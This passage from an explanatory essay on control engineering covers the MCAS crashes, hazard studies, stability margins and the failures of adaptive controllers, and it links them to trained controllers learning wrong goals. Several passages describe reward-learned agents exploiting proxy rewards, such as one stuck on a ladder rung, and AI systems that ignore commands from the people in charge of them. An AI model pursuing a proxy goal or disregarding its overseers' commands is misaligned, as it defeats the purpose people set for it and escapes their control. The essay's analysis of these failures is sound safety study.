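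A sensor can also work perfectly but measure the wrong thing. *What Went Wrong?*, chemical engineer Trevor Kletz's collection of accident histories, describes a plant that relied on a water supply whose pressure was normally high enough for fighting fires. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded, and staff made another supply available. One day someone shut off the supply by mistake. The closed line kept its pressure, so the alarm didn't sound. The designers had wanted to know whether water was available, but the alarm detected only low pressure. Presumably, in every case they had thought of, a loss of water also lowered the pressure.

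On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false sensor reading triggered a written rule, with far worse results. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the main wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if it becomes too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one.

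Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018. Keneally (2019) reported in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* that a replacement sensor on the aircraft had an undetected bias of 21 degrees. According to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), someone had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair, and its high reading caused MCAS to trim the nose down. When the pilots trimmed the nose back up with a switch, releasing the switch reset MCAS, which trimmed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so the commands added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator alone. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, after a single sensor failure had again activated MCAS. The two crashes killed 346 people (House Transportation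 Committee, *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*, 2020).

The MCAS code contained no goal of putting the aircraft into a dive, although someone who saw only the stabilizer's movements might have inferred one and would have predicted the next command correctly. MCAS followed its rule, and the specification error was to let one unverified reading trigger that rule repeatedly. AIN (2020), an aviation news service, reported that engineers designed MCAS around a single sensor because Boeing's safety analysis did not rate the system-level risks as catastrophic. The Indonesian investigators listed that design among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Another factor was that the alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional indicator.

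Boeing repaired the software by making MCAS compare both sensors, allowing it one activation for each episode of high angle of attack, and limiting its total movement so that the pilots would always have enough elevator control left. These changes kept the purpose of MCAS the same but increased the evidence required to activate it and reduced the harm it could do when that evidence was bad.

### Setpoints are means to an end

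The owner of a plant rarely wants 80 °C for its own sake, even if it is measured perfectly. The heated water might feed a reactor, and the owner wants a pure product. Someone chose 80 °C because it gives good purity with the usual feed and a fresh catalyst. As the catalyst ages, the best temperature may rise to 84 °C, but the loop will keep holding 80 °C while the purity falls. If a suitable analyzer exists, engineers measure purity too and add a slower loop that adjusts the temperature setpoint. Otherwise an operator looks at the laboratory results and types in a new setpoint. Both solutions depend on everybody knowing that the temperature is a means to purity.

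That knowledge can disappear when rewards are learned. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

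With ε = 1% and M = 100, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and yields a reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible average. Now suppose the designers mistakenly assign a reward of 5 to the intermediate state because reaching it is a good sign. An agent that stops there then receives 5 per step forever, while one that keeps going receives 105 per circuit, or about 1.03 per step. Training will therefore favor stopping in the intermediate state, where the true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

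Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as a proxy reward that blends the true reward r with the value V of each state, meaning how much reward one can expect to follow from it:

r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant to it makes no difference. For any fixed β above zero, however small, the best policy for r̂ provably gets the worst possible true reward once M is large enough and ε small enough. A common way of learning rewards from human choices produces this blend. People who compare two short clips of behavior tend to prefer the one that is leading to a good outcome, and the learning method records that preference as immediate reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a reward learned from people climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

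This specification error arises only in certain environments. Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment vulnerable: states with high reward are hard to revisit, and there are valuable but unrewarding states where the agent can linger. A continuous plant mostly lacks these properties. The reactor makes good product whenever its feed is at the right temperature, so a controller that "lingers" at the setpoint is doing its job. In a batch plant, however, an operator heats a vessel, holds it at temperature for two hours, and then empties it to get the product. A policy that earned reward for each minute at temperature might never empty the vessel. Conventional control avoids this problem because engineers write the sequence as steps with a timer, and the temperature loop doesn't control when the batch ends.

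### What goes wrong in practice

The best-known figures on the causes of control system failures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, which analyzed 34 incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the shares by primary cause, and the number of incidents follows from them:

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
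|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification sets out what the control system has to do, so the largest group is made up of systems whose task people had described inadequately. The fire-water alarm plausibly belongs in this group, and Kletz opens the chapter describing the alarm with HSE's finding.

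The numbers deserve less weight than they usually get. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) states that its analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995, so every incident is more than thirty years old. The booklet uses its cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, and cases picked for that purpose are unlikely to be representative. They include crushed workers, an acid spill, a microwave injury and a listing drilling rig, so they are not all failures of process control. With only 34 incidents, each one moves a share by about three percentage points. HSE knew it needed more data, and *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, 2002) described plans for a successor based on more incidents, but the 2003 edition still relied on the original 34. *Avoiding errors when designing safety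 systems* (IPESearch, 2024) nevertheless calls the booklet one of the most cited publications on functional safety.

Hardly anyone ran an industrial process with a trained policy before 1995, so HSE's sample could not have contained a case of goal misgeneralization. HSE's categories would also have hidden such a case, because they sorted causes by the stage at which they arose. If a policy had learned the wrong temperature, an investigator would probably have filed the incident under design, or under specification if the training data had left something out. The study is decent evidence that wrong requirements are common in control systems, but it doesn't show how often trained controllers learn wrong goals.

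### How hazard studies look for wrong objectives

Since no theorem can show that a requirement is the right one, engineers look for bad requirements by organized pessimism. The usual method in the process industries is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team that includes designers, operators and maintenance staff goes through the plant one section at a time. For each section they state what it should do, then combine a list of guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than") with quantities such as flow and temperature. For every combination that could really happen, they write down causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Part of the record for the heated tank might look like this:

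| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More temperature | Sensor reads low; wrong setpoint; valve sticks open | Water overheats | Shutdown system with its own sensor |
| Less temperature | Steam supply fails | Reaction downstream slows | Low-temperature alarm |
| No flow | Feed pump stops | Water in the tank boils | None yet: add a flow switch that shuts off the steam |

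The last row is the kind of problem the method is good at finding. The temperature sensor sits in the outlet pipe, so its reading is a good proxy for the tank temperature only while water is flowing. If the flow stops, the water around the sensor cools while the water in the tank gets hotter, and the controller responds to the falling reading by adding steam. This happens even though every component works, the setpoint is correct, and the controller does what its designers wrote.

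System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, starts from the commands instead of the pipes. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long. They then look for scenarios that would lead to each harmful case. For MCAS, "commands nose-down when the angle of attack is not high" would be an early entry, and "the sensor reads high" would be an obvious scenario. The method doesn't ensure that people draw the right conclusion. Boeing did carry out a safety analysis, but it rated the failure's severity low enough to allow a single sensor.

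STPA can accommodate wrong goals. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI systems that do not carry out commands from the people in charge of them. In one scenario, an AI optimizes only some of the intended goals and ignores commands that serve the others. In another, an AI ranks its goals differently from what people intended. For MPC, a team could check the ranking by reading the weights in the cost function. For a trained policy, the same scenario identifies a possible problem, but the team would have to think of the right experiments and run them to find out whether the problem exists.

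### How much engineers are known to worry

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks control engineers whether they worry about a trained controller learning the wrong goal. The claim that they rarely do is an inference, mostly from the lack of any mention of the problem. The survey by Ford and colleagues does not list it among the causes of poor performance, and HSE's categories do not include it. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) is more relevant because it discusses what keeps machine learning out of process control, including safety requirements and a shortage of good data. To win practitioners' trust, it recommends methods that guarantee safety margins on product specifications and process constraints. Those guarantees address whether the controller will stay within limits, not whether it has learned the right goal. This recommendation is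 researchers' advice on how to persuade practitioners, not the result of polling them.

Control engineers may rarely discuss goal misgeneralization because a written objective protects them, or because they have never worked with a trained controller. Some may test for it under another name, for example by trying a neural network at setpoints that were missing from its training data. A survey could ask people who have commissioned trained controllers which failures they tested for and which they found. Until someone runs that survey, the claim that engineers rarely worry is well supported for PID and MPC, where they have little reason to, but close to a guess for the few engineers who work with trained policies.

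## Stability margins, and controllers that lost them by adapting

Integral action brings the heated tank to its setpoint only if the temperature settles, and moving the sensor too far down the outlet pipe kept it from settling. Every model of a plant is somewhat wrong, so engineers calculate in advance how wrong the model can be before the loop becomes unstable, which they call the stability margin. It is control engineering's most general protection against distribution shift, because engineers only have to predict how large a change could be, not which change will occur.

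### Three margins for the tank

The arithmetic is easiest if the PI controller keeps its gain of 2.5 but has an integral time of 10 minutes instead of 8, to match the tank's time constant. In the notation of control theory, the tank is then 2e^(−s)/(10s + 1) and the controller is 2.5(10s + 1)/(10s). The factor 10s + 1 cancels when we multiply them, which leaves a very simple loop:

L(s) = 0.5·e^(−s)/s

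Suppose we cut the loop at the sensor and feed the controller a sine wave of frequency ω radians per minute in place of the real reading. After passing through the controller, valve and tank, the wave has 0.5/ω times its original height. The division by s makes it lag by 90°, and the one-minute delay adds a lag of ω radians. The controller also turns the wave upside down, because it subtracts the measurement from the setpoint. If the two lags add up to 180°, the wave therefore returns in step with the original, and if it is also at least as high, the oscillation continues by itself once the loop is reconnected.

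The lag reaches 180° at ω = π/2, or about 1.57 radians per minute. At that frequency the wave returns at 0.32 times its original height, so the loop's gain could be 3.1 times larger, a factor called the gain margin, before the wave sustained itself. At ω = 0.5 the wave returns at full height and lags by 119°. The phase margin is the 61° left before the lag reaches 180°. At that frequency, 61° of lag corresponds to 2.1 minutes of extra delay, which is the delay margin.

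| Margin | Value | A change that would use it up | Swings at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 3.1 | Each extra 1% of valve opening gives 6.3 °C instead of 2 °C | Every 4 minutes |
| Phase | 61° | A sluggish valve adds 61° of lag at 0.5 radians per minute | Every 13 minutes |
| Delay | 2.1 minutes | The sensor registers a change after 3.1 minutes instead of 1 | Every 13 minutes |

The last column helps an operator because the period of the swings is a clue to what has changed. With the original integral time of 8 minutes, the margins are almost the same, at 3.1, 58° and 2.0 minutes. Textbooks usually recommend a gain margin between 2 and 5 and a phase margin between 30° and 60°, so this is an ordinary, fairly cautious loop.

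Each margin assumes that everything else stays as modelled. This loop is stable exactly when the gain, as a multiple of its modelled value, times the delay in minutes is less than π. If the gain doubles and the delay grows to 1.6 minutes, each change is well within its own margin, but the product is 3.2, so the loop is unstable.

Real changes often happen together. If an operator reduces the water flow, the same steam heats less water, the water stays in the tank longer, and it takes longer to reach the sensor in the outlet pipe. If the whole delay is in that pipe, halving the flow doubles all three numbers that describe the tank, and the gain margin falls from 3.1 to 1.5. At a third of the original flow, the loop is barely unstable.

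### A guarantee for a whole set of plants

Engineers can deal with combined changes by putting a limit on the total error of the model. Write the real plant as the model multiplied by 1 + Δ, where Δ is the relative error. It can be different at every frequency, and nobody knows what it is, but the engineer has a bound W(ω) on its size. The small-gain theorem then says that if the loop is stable with the model, it is stable with every real plant inside the bound (as long as Δ is itself stable) provided that

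W(ω)·|T(jω)| < 1 at every frequency, where T = L/(1 + L)

T describes how strongly the measured temperature follows a setpoint that varies at frequency ω. The idea behind the theorem is that the model's error produces a signal that travels round the loop, and the signal dies out if it comes back smaller after every trip.

For the tank, |T| is 1 for very slow changes and falls steadily as they get faster. It is 0.5 for waves with a period of about four minutes and 0.09 for waves with a period of 75 seconds. The allowable model error is therefore almost 100% for slow changes, 200% for four-minute waves, and more than 1,000% for 75-second waves. An engineer can know very little about how the pipes and the valve behave at high frequencies because the controller hardly responds at those frequencies.

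Such a broad guarantee is conservative. The theorem covers a gain of up to twice the modelled value and an extra delay of up to about 1.4 minutes, but the loop would stay stable with up to 3.1 times the gain or 2.1 minutes of extra delay. The guaranteed limits are lower because the theorem must hold for the worst error of a given size, and a pure change of gain is not the worst. The theorem also takes the bound W as given, so engineers have to set it from plant tests and their own judgment.

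### An optimal controller with almost no margin

In the 1960s and 1970s, there was some reason to expect an optimal controller to be robust as well. If a controller can measure every variable of a linear plant, the feedback rule that minimizes a quadratic cost always has good margins: the loop stays stable if its gain falls by less than half or rises by any amount, and its phase margin is at least 60°. But a real plant rarely has a sensor for every variable. The standard solution, known as linear-quadratic-Gaussian or LQG control, adds a Kalman filter, which uses a model of the plant to estimate the missing variables from noisy measurements. The combination is the best possible controller for that model, cost and noise.

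In 1978 John Doyle showed that it has no guaranteed margins at all. His counterexample has only two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the control, y is the measurement, and w and v are random disturbances with intensities σ and 1. The controller minimizes the average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal feedback gains are both f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gains are both d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now suppose the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. A necessary condition for stability is

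m < 1 + 1/(d·f)

If q and σ are both 1, an actuator 6% stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. If both are 10,000, an increase of 0.01% or a decrease of 1% is enough to do so. Designers at the time often raised q and σ believing this would make a controller less sensitive to errors, but here it made the controller more sensitive. An ordinary PID controller, tuned for the same plant with Skogestad's rule, stays stable if the actuator's strength falls to a third or rises without limit, although it tolerates less extra delay than the LQG controller with q and σ at 1.

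Optimality gives no protection because the cost function doesn't penalize reliance on the model. The Kalman filter predicts the effect of each command assuming that m is exactly 1, and the feedback rule uses that prediction as if it were reliable. Averaging the cost over random disturbances doesn't help, because those disturbances don't include changes in the actuator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' comparison of average reward with worst-case regret offers a similar lesson, that an average protects only against the situations included in it. Doyle concluded that designers of LQG controllers, like designers of PID loops, have to check the margins of each design.

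### The loss of the X-15-3

A fixed controller has to be tuned cautiously enough for the most difficult conditions it will meet, which makes it slower than necessary in all the others. An adaptive controller, which adjusts its own parameters as it runs, can avoid that compromise, yet few members of the IFAC committee rated adaptive control as high-impact. Engineers are cautious about it partly because of a crash in 1967.

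The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that reached Mach 6.7 and altitudes above 350,000 feet. Air density varied enormously during a flight, and the effect of moving a control surface varied with it. Two of the three aircraft had conventional stability systems, and the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive one called the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96's designers wanted the gains to be near their critical values at all times. The system monitored its own output at the frequencies where instability would first show. When it detected oscillation, it lowered the gains, and otherwise it raised them. On the heated tank, such a device would deliberately use up the gain margin, raising the controller gain from 2.5 toward 7.9 until the temperature began to swing every four minutes, and then backing off.

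This generally worked very well. Pilots rated the X-15-3 as good as or better than the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft's 65th mission. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the trouble began one minute after launch, when the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had required tests of the experiment under flight conditions, because it was not considered critical to the flight. Adams reported warning lights, and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight. Adams was using an instrument with two display modes, and probably read it as if it were in the other mode. Ground control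 kept saying that things looked "real good".

At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 drove the control surfaces into a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither grows nor dies away. The surfaces swung between the ends of their range at their maximum speed of 26° per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

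Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that the MH-96 was already known to oscillate when its gains were near their maximum. But they conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Disengaging the MH-96, as Adams was supposed to do when switching to the other control stick, would probably have prevented the oscillation. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

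Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, modeling the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the spin, the dive and the limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault and completed the maneuver. Their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller goes further than the evidence supports, because the simulation tested only one assumed fault, used a PID controller in place of the pilot, and could not reproduce the recovery from the spin. A better controller also would not have corrected the misread instrument or the reassurances from the ground. The simulation is still good evidence that the MH-96 could not maintain control once the aircraft stopped responding as its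 designers expected.

The adaptive control planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15's design, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

### Adaptation is another feedback loop

The MH-96 adjusted its gains according to a simple test for oscillation. Another early approach, the MIT rule, compares the plant's response with a reference model, which describes how the plant ought to respond. Let e be the difference between the two. The rule moves each adjustable parameter θ in the direction that reduces e²:

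dθ/dt = −γ·e·(∂e/∂θ)

The number γ sets the speed of adaptation. The adaptation is gradient descent, the same basic idea that trains neural networks, except that the plant is running while the parameters change.

Suppose the rule adjusts θ, the distance the tank's valve moves for each degree of temperature change an operator requests. When the operator requests a change of r degrees, adjusting θ moves the valve by an amount proportional to r, and the derivative ∂e/∂θ is also proportional to r. The adaptation therefore forms a second feedback loop whose gain is proportional to r². If requesting a 10 °C change gives this loop a third of the gain at which it becomes unstable, requesting a 20 °C change gives it four thirds of that gain. An engineer who tested only the 10 °C change would not see the instability.

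In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) lists the MIT rule among methods that failed for reasons that weren't immediately apparent, and considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted. The r² in this example shows one reason such failures are hard to foresee. In a linear loop with fixed parameters, a larger setpoint change produces a larger response but can't make the loop unstable. Once the parameters adapt, stability also depends on the inputs.

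### Settings that the data can't tell apart

Another difficulty arises when everything is quiet. Consider a plant simpler than the tank, with no delay:

dy/dt = −y + u

The controller is u = a·r − b·y, where r is the setpoint and a and b are parameters to be learned. Together they give dy/dt = a·r − (1 + b)·y, so y settles at a·r/(1 + b). With a constant setpoint of r = 1, y settles at exactly 1 whenever

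a − b = 1

The pairs (a, b) = (1, 0), (3, 2) and (100, 99) all satisfy this. While y stays at 1, a year of measurements would not distinguish them. But where the line reaches b = −1, the plant no longer returns to its setpoint after a disturbance, and below that any disturbance grows.

Only a varying setpoint distinguishes the pairs. Changing it once, from 1 to 2, distinguishes them only briefly. The output settles at 2 with every stable pair on the line, but it gets there three times as fast with (3, 2) as with (1, 0). If the setpoint keeps varying as a sine wave with a frequency of 1, the output's amplitude is 95% of the setpoint's with (3, 2) and 71% with (1, 0).

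Control theorists call this requirement persistent excitation. Collect the signals that multiply the parameters into a vector φ = (r, −y). The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, in every window of that length,

∫ φφᵀ dt ≥ α·I

Changing the parameters in any direction must continue to have a visible effect on the data. With r = y = 1, φ is always (1, −1), so raising a and b by the same amount has no visible effect because the two changes cancel.

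Sensor noise then determines where the parameters go. A common adaptation rule is da/dt = −γ·e·r and db/dt = γ·e·y, where e is the measured y minus the reference model's response. The noise appears in both e and y, so their product contains the noise squared, which is never negative and slowly pushes b upward. This lowers the output slightly below 1, and the rule raises a in response. For fast noise with variance v, each parameter drifts upward at an average rate of about γ·v/2. The two climb the line together while y stays close to 1, so the loop looks well behaved to the operator.

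In this simple plant the climb does no harm, since a higher b only makes the response faster. Real plants have fast dynamics that the model leaves out, and they become unstable if b gets too high. When the parameters reach that limit, the output suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation can supply the missing excitation, so the adaptation returns the parameters to good values. The loop then settles until drift causes the next oscillation. Engineers call this bursting, and it is another of the failures in Anderson's review.

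Persistent excitation would prevent the drift, but it means disturbing the process deliberately and indefinitely. A plant manager wants a steady 80 °C, and the controller can learn least about the process when the temperature is steady.

### Rohrs's counterexample

By 1980 several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew a limit on the plant's complexity, including how many stages of lag separated its input from its output. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) tested what happened when that assumption was slightly wrong.

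The designer in their example believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), which responds with a time constant of one second. The real plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor is about fifteen times faster and well damped, so it hardly affects the plant's response to a slow command. The reference model is 3/(s + 3).

Let k be the feedback gain, which plays the part of b in the simpler example. The behavior of the loop with k fixed depends on the roots of

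s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k

For a cubic s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ with positive coefficients, the Routh test says that the loop is stable exactly when a₂·a₁ is greater than a₀. Here that means 31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, or

k < 7,800/458 ≈ 17.03

At the stability limit, the loop oscillates at √259 ≈ 16.1 radians per second. Rohrs and colleagues started their controller at k = 0.65, which gives a gain margin of 26. If the designer's simple plant model were correct, k = 1 would match the reference model. A fixed controller with either gain would be far from instability.

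They then let the controller adapt, with these results:

| Setpoint | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Oscillation grows, then violent instability |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle while k drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Output settles for a long time with an error while k drifts until the loop is unstable |

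The runs at 16.1 radians per second fail because of the adaptation loop. At that frequency, the hidden dynamics make the error return in the wrong phase, so each correction reinforces the error that caused it. In the run with a varying setpoint, this happened while the parameters were still well inside the range that would have been safe for a fixed controller.

In the last two runs the feedback gain drifts, as b does in the simpler example. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, which agrees with a drift proportional to the noise variance. A small disturbance only postpones the failure, so a week-long trial run in a plant might not reveal it.

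The runs at 8 and 16.1 radians per second show that a varying setpoint can either help the controller or destabilize the loop. Variation provides useful information only at frequencies where the controller's model is approximately right. At higher frequencies, no choice of the two parameters can make the plant match the reference model, and the controller keeps adjusting them in response to an error it cannot remove.

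Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, concluded that none of the algorithms they studied could be used with confidence, because instability "will set in" with high probability. In the 1983 version, they softened this to "can result" and thanked two colleagues for pointing out errors in the earlier simulations. The objection still held after those corrections. Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, cite a later proof by Georgiou and Smith that arbitrarily small errors in the model can destabilize a conventional adaptive controller.

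### What the remedies cost

Anderson's review explains both the failures and how to avoid them. For the MIT rule, engineers usually keep adaptation much slower than the plant so that the two loops don't interfere, just as with the layers of control in a plant. To prevent bursting, they can add excitation or stop adaptation when the error is no larger than the noise. To stop drift, they can confine the parameters to a preset range or add a leak that constantly pulls them back toward a safe value.

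The leak is a good example of how such protection can reduce accuracy. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* shows that the delay margin of a standard adaptive controller shrinks to zero as adaptation gets faster. In one simulation, a delay of 0.002 seconds made the loop unstable. With an added term that acts as a leak, the same loop tolerated a delay of up to 0.28 seconds, but the output settled at 1.5 instead of 1, losing the accuracy that adaptation was meant to provide. Nguyen also calculated the smallest strength of this term that keeps Rohrs's plant stable, but the calculation uses the hidden dynamics, which the designer is not supposed to know.

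Anderson also points out that a model fitted to data from one controller is valid only for a limited range of other controllers. In Rohrs's example, the simple plant 2/(s + 1) predicts the loop's behavior quite well at k = 0.65. At k = 20 it predicts a very fast, stable response, while the real loop oscillates out of control. An adaptive controller that moved directly to k = 20 based on its model would cause the distribution shift that made the model wrong. The precaution is to change the controller in small steps and refit the model after each one.

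Anderson also reviews multiple model adaptive control. Engineers prepare several models of the plant, for example at high, medium and low flow, and design a fixed controller for each. A supervisor program then switches to the controller whose model best fits recent measurements. Engineers can check the margins of every controller before the plant starts. They still have to make sure that the models are close enough for each condition the plant will run in to have a suitable controller, and that the supervisor does not pick the wrong one.

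A newer method, L1 adaptive control, separates the speed of adaptation from the robustness of the loop. Dobrokhodov and colleagues flight-tested Rohrs's counterexample on a small drone, adding artificial dynamics that the adaptive controllers had not been designed for. They first used a conventional adaptive controller to confirm that the setup reproduced Rohrs's instability, and found that the older modifications restored stability. The L1 controller stayed stable and behaved predictably. Several of the researchers had helped develop the method, so the trial was not neutral, but Lena Valavani, one of Rohrs's original coauthors, also took part.

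### How far this resembles a wrong goal

The line a − b = 1 resembles the tank policy's training data, in which the setpoint was always 80 °C. In both cases, several rules fit all the system's data so far and differ only in conditions it hasn't encountered. The remedy in both cases is to vary the setpoint, but an adaptive controller needs it to vary at suitable frequencies.

Every stable pair on the line tracks the same setpoint, so the data leave open how quickly the controller responds and how close it is to instability, but not its target value of y. Rohrs's controller and the MH-96 failed by oscillating until they were useless or destructive, not by competently tracking a different target, so these were capability failures.

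One more parameter would bring the two problems closer together. Let the controller be u = a·r − b·y + c, where c is a learned constant. At r = 1, it holds y at 1 whenever a + c − b = 1, and one solution is a = 0, b = 9, c = 10. This controller does not use the setpoint, but it still regulates y competently, reducing the effect of a steady disturbance to a tenth of what it would be with no feedback. If an operator changes the setpoint to 2, the controller still holds y at 1, so it has learned the wrong goal with only three parameters and no neural network.

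If adaptation is still running, the controller keeps comparing y with a reference model that follows the written setpoint. The change to 2 produces a large error, and the controller starts to correct a, b and c. If the parameters were frozen before the change, nothing corrects them. Most trained policies are frozen after deployment, so they can keep a wrong goal. However, continued adaptation can make a controller unstable.

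Stability margins would not reveal the wrong goal either. The controller with a = 0 is very stable and would pass any test of how much gain or delay it could tolerate. Engineers can rely on margins because they also know that the setpoint enters the controller where it should.

### What the guarantee assumes

The small-gain guarantee requires a model of the plant and a bound on the model's error at every frequency. The model can be crude, as it is for the tank, but the bound has to be true. Rohrs and colleagues call it "futile to try to model unmodeled dynamics", and robust control instead bounds how large their effect could be. An engineer can estimate this bound by moving the valve at various speeds and comparing the temperature with the model's prediction.

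If a camera pointed at a dial thermometer replaces the temperature sensor, and a neural network that receives the picture replaces the controller, the network's input also depends on the lighting, the camera angle, and anyone who walks past. Nobody has a model that predicts all those pixels from the state of the plant, and there is no obvious way to measure the error. Switching on a lamp changes nearly every pixel but not the temperature, while moving the thin needle from 80 to 90 °C changes very few pixels. A bound on the difference between pictures that is loose enough to allow for the lamp would also allow the needle to point anywhere.

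Written instructions have the same problem, but worse. "Keep the tank above 80 °C" and "keep the tank below 80 °C" differ by one word but require opposite actions. "Don't let the water cool to less than 80 °C" shares few words with the first instruction but means almost the same thing. Without a measure of distance that reflects these differences in meaning, an engineer has no number to use in place of W(ω) and can't check the small-gain condition.

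## Operating limits and independent shutdown systems

If a neural network controlled the heated tank using pictures of a dial, nobody could calculate its stability margin. An engineer could still keep the water from boiling by adding a second thermometer and a switch that cuts off the steam at 95 °C. This works with any controller, and most plants with a serious hazard already have a similar system.

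### The operating envelope

A plant's operating envelope is the range of states and actions that its designers intend and permit. In its guidance on control systems, HSE distinguishes between normal and safe operating limits. Controllers keep the plant within the normal limits, and protection systems act at the safe limits, which lie further out. For the tank, the normal range might be 65 to 85 °C, with an alarm at 88 °C and a shutdown at 95 °C.

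The steam valve provides the simplest limit, because no command can open it beyond 100%. Engineers call this saturation, and they can reduce the maximum opening with a mechanical stop. A stop at 35% would keep the tank at or below 90 °C as long as the flow is normal and the feed water is no warmer than 20 °C. It would also slow heating, so going from 70 to 80 °C would take at least 8 minutes instead of less than 4. If the water flow halved, each 1% of opening would heat the water by 4 °C, and it could boil even with the stop in place, because the stop limits only the steam.

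A rate limit restricts how fast the valve may move. Suppose a faulty controller that has been holding 80 °C suddenly commands the valve to open fully. Without a rate limit, the water reaches 95 °C in about 2 minutes. If the valve can move only 5 points a minute, the water takes 7 minutes, which gives an operator some chance to step in. The limit also adds lag, which reduces phase margin.

An interlock blocks an action that could start a hazard. On the tank, it would keep the steam valve shut unless water was flowing. An alarm relies on a person to act, and HSE typically assumes that the person will fail to act correctly one time in ten, or one in a hundred where the company has taken exceptional care. A shutdown system, or trip, acts automatically. It consists of a sensor, some logic and a valve, and a spring usually closes the valve if the power or the signal fails. HSE advises that a trip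 should not normally reset itself. If the tank is a closed vessel, it also has a relief valve, which works without electricity or software because a spring holds it shut until the pressure inside pushes it open.

### Protection that ignores the controller's goal

The trip compares one temperature with 95 °C. If the temperature is higher, it cuts off the steam, whether the cause is a faulty sensor, an operator's typing error, windup or a trained policy that steers toward 110 °C. Its designers had to know what overheated water does, but not how the controller chooses its commands.

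The usual risk calculation assumes that the controller will fail. HSE does not accept a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years, for an ordinary process control system. It tells engineers to treat such a failure as part of what starts an accident, and not to count the control system as protection against one. An engineer who already assumes that the controller will sometimes do something dangerous has less reason to ask whether a wrong goal might be the cause.

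This protection limits the damage a wrong goal can cause, but it doesn't reveal that the goal is wrong. The policy that holds 80 °C when the operator wants 70 °C never comes near the trip point, so it can spoil every batch downstream while the safety systems correctly remain inactive.

A wrong goal can also weaken the protection by causing more demands on the safety system than its designers planned for. If a policy has learned to run the tank at 94 °C, still inside the envelope, any small disturbance will set off the trip. HSE warns that ordinary controllers can have the same effect when they are failing.

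### Safety integrity levels

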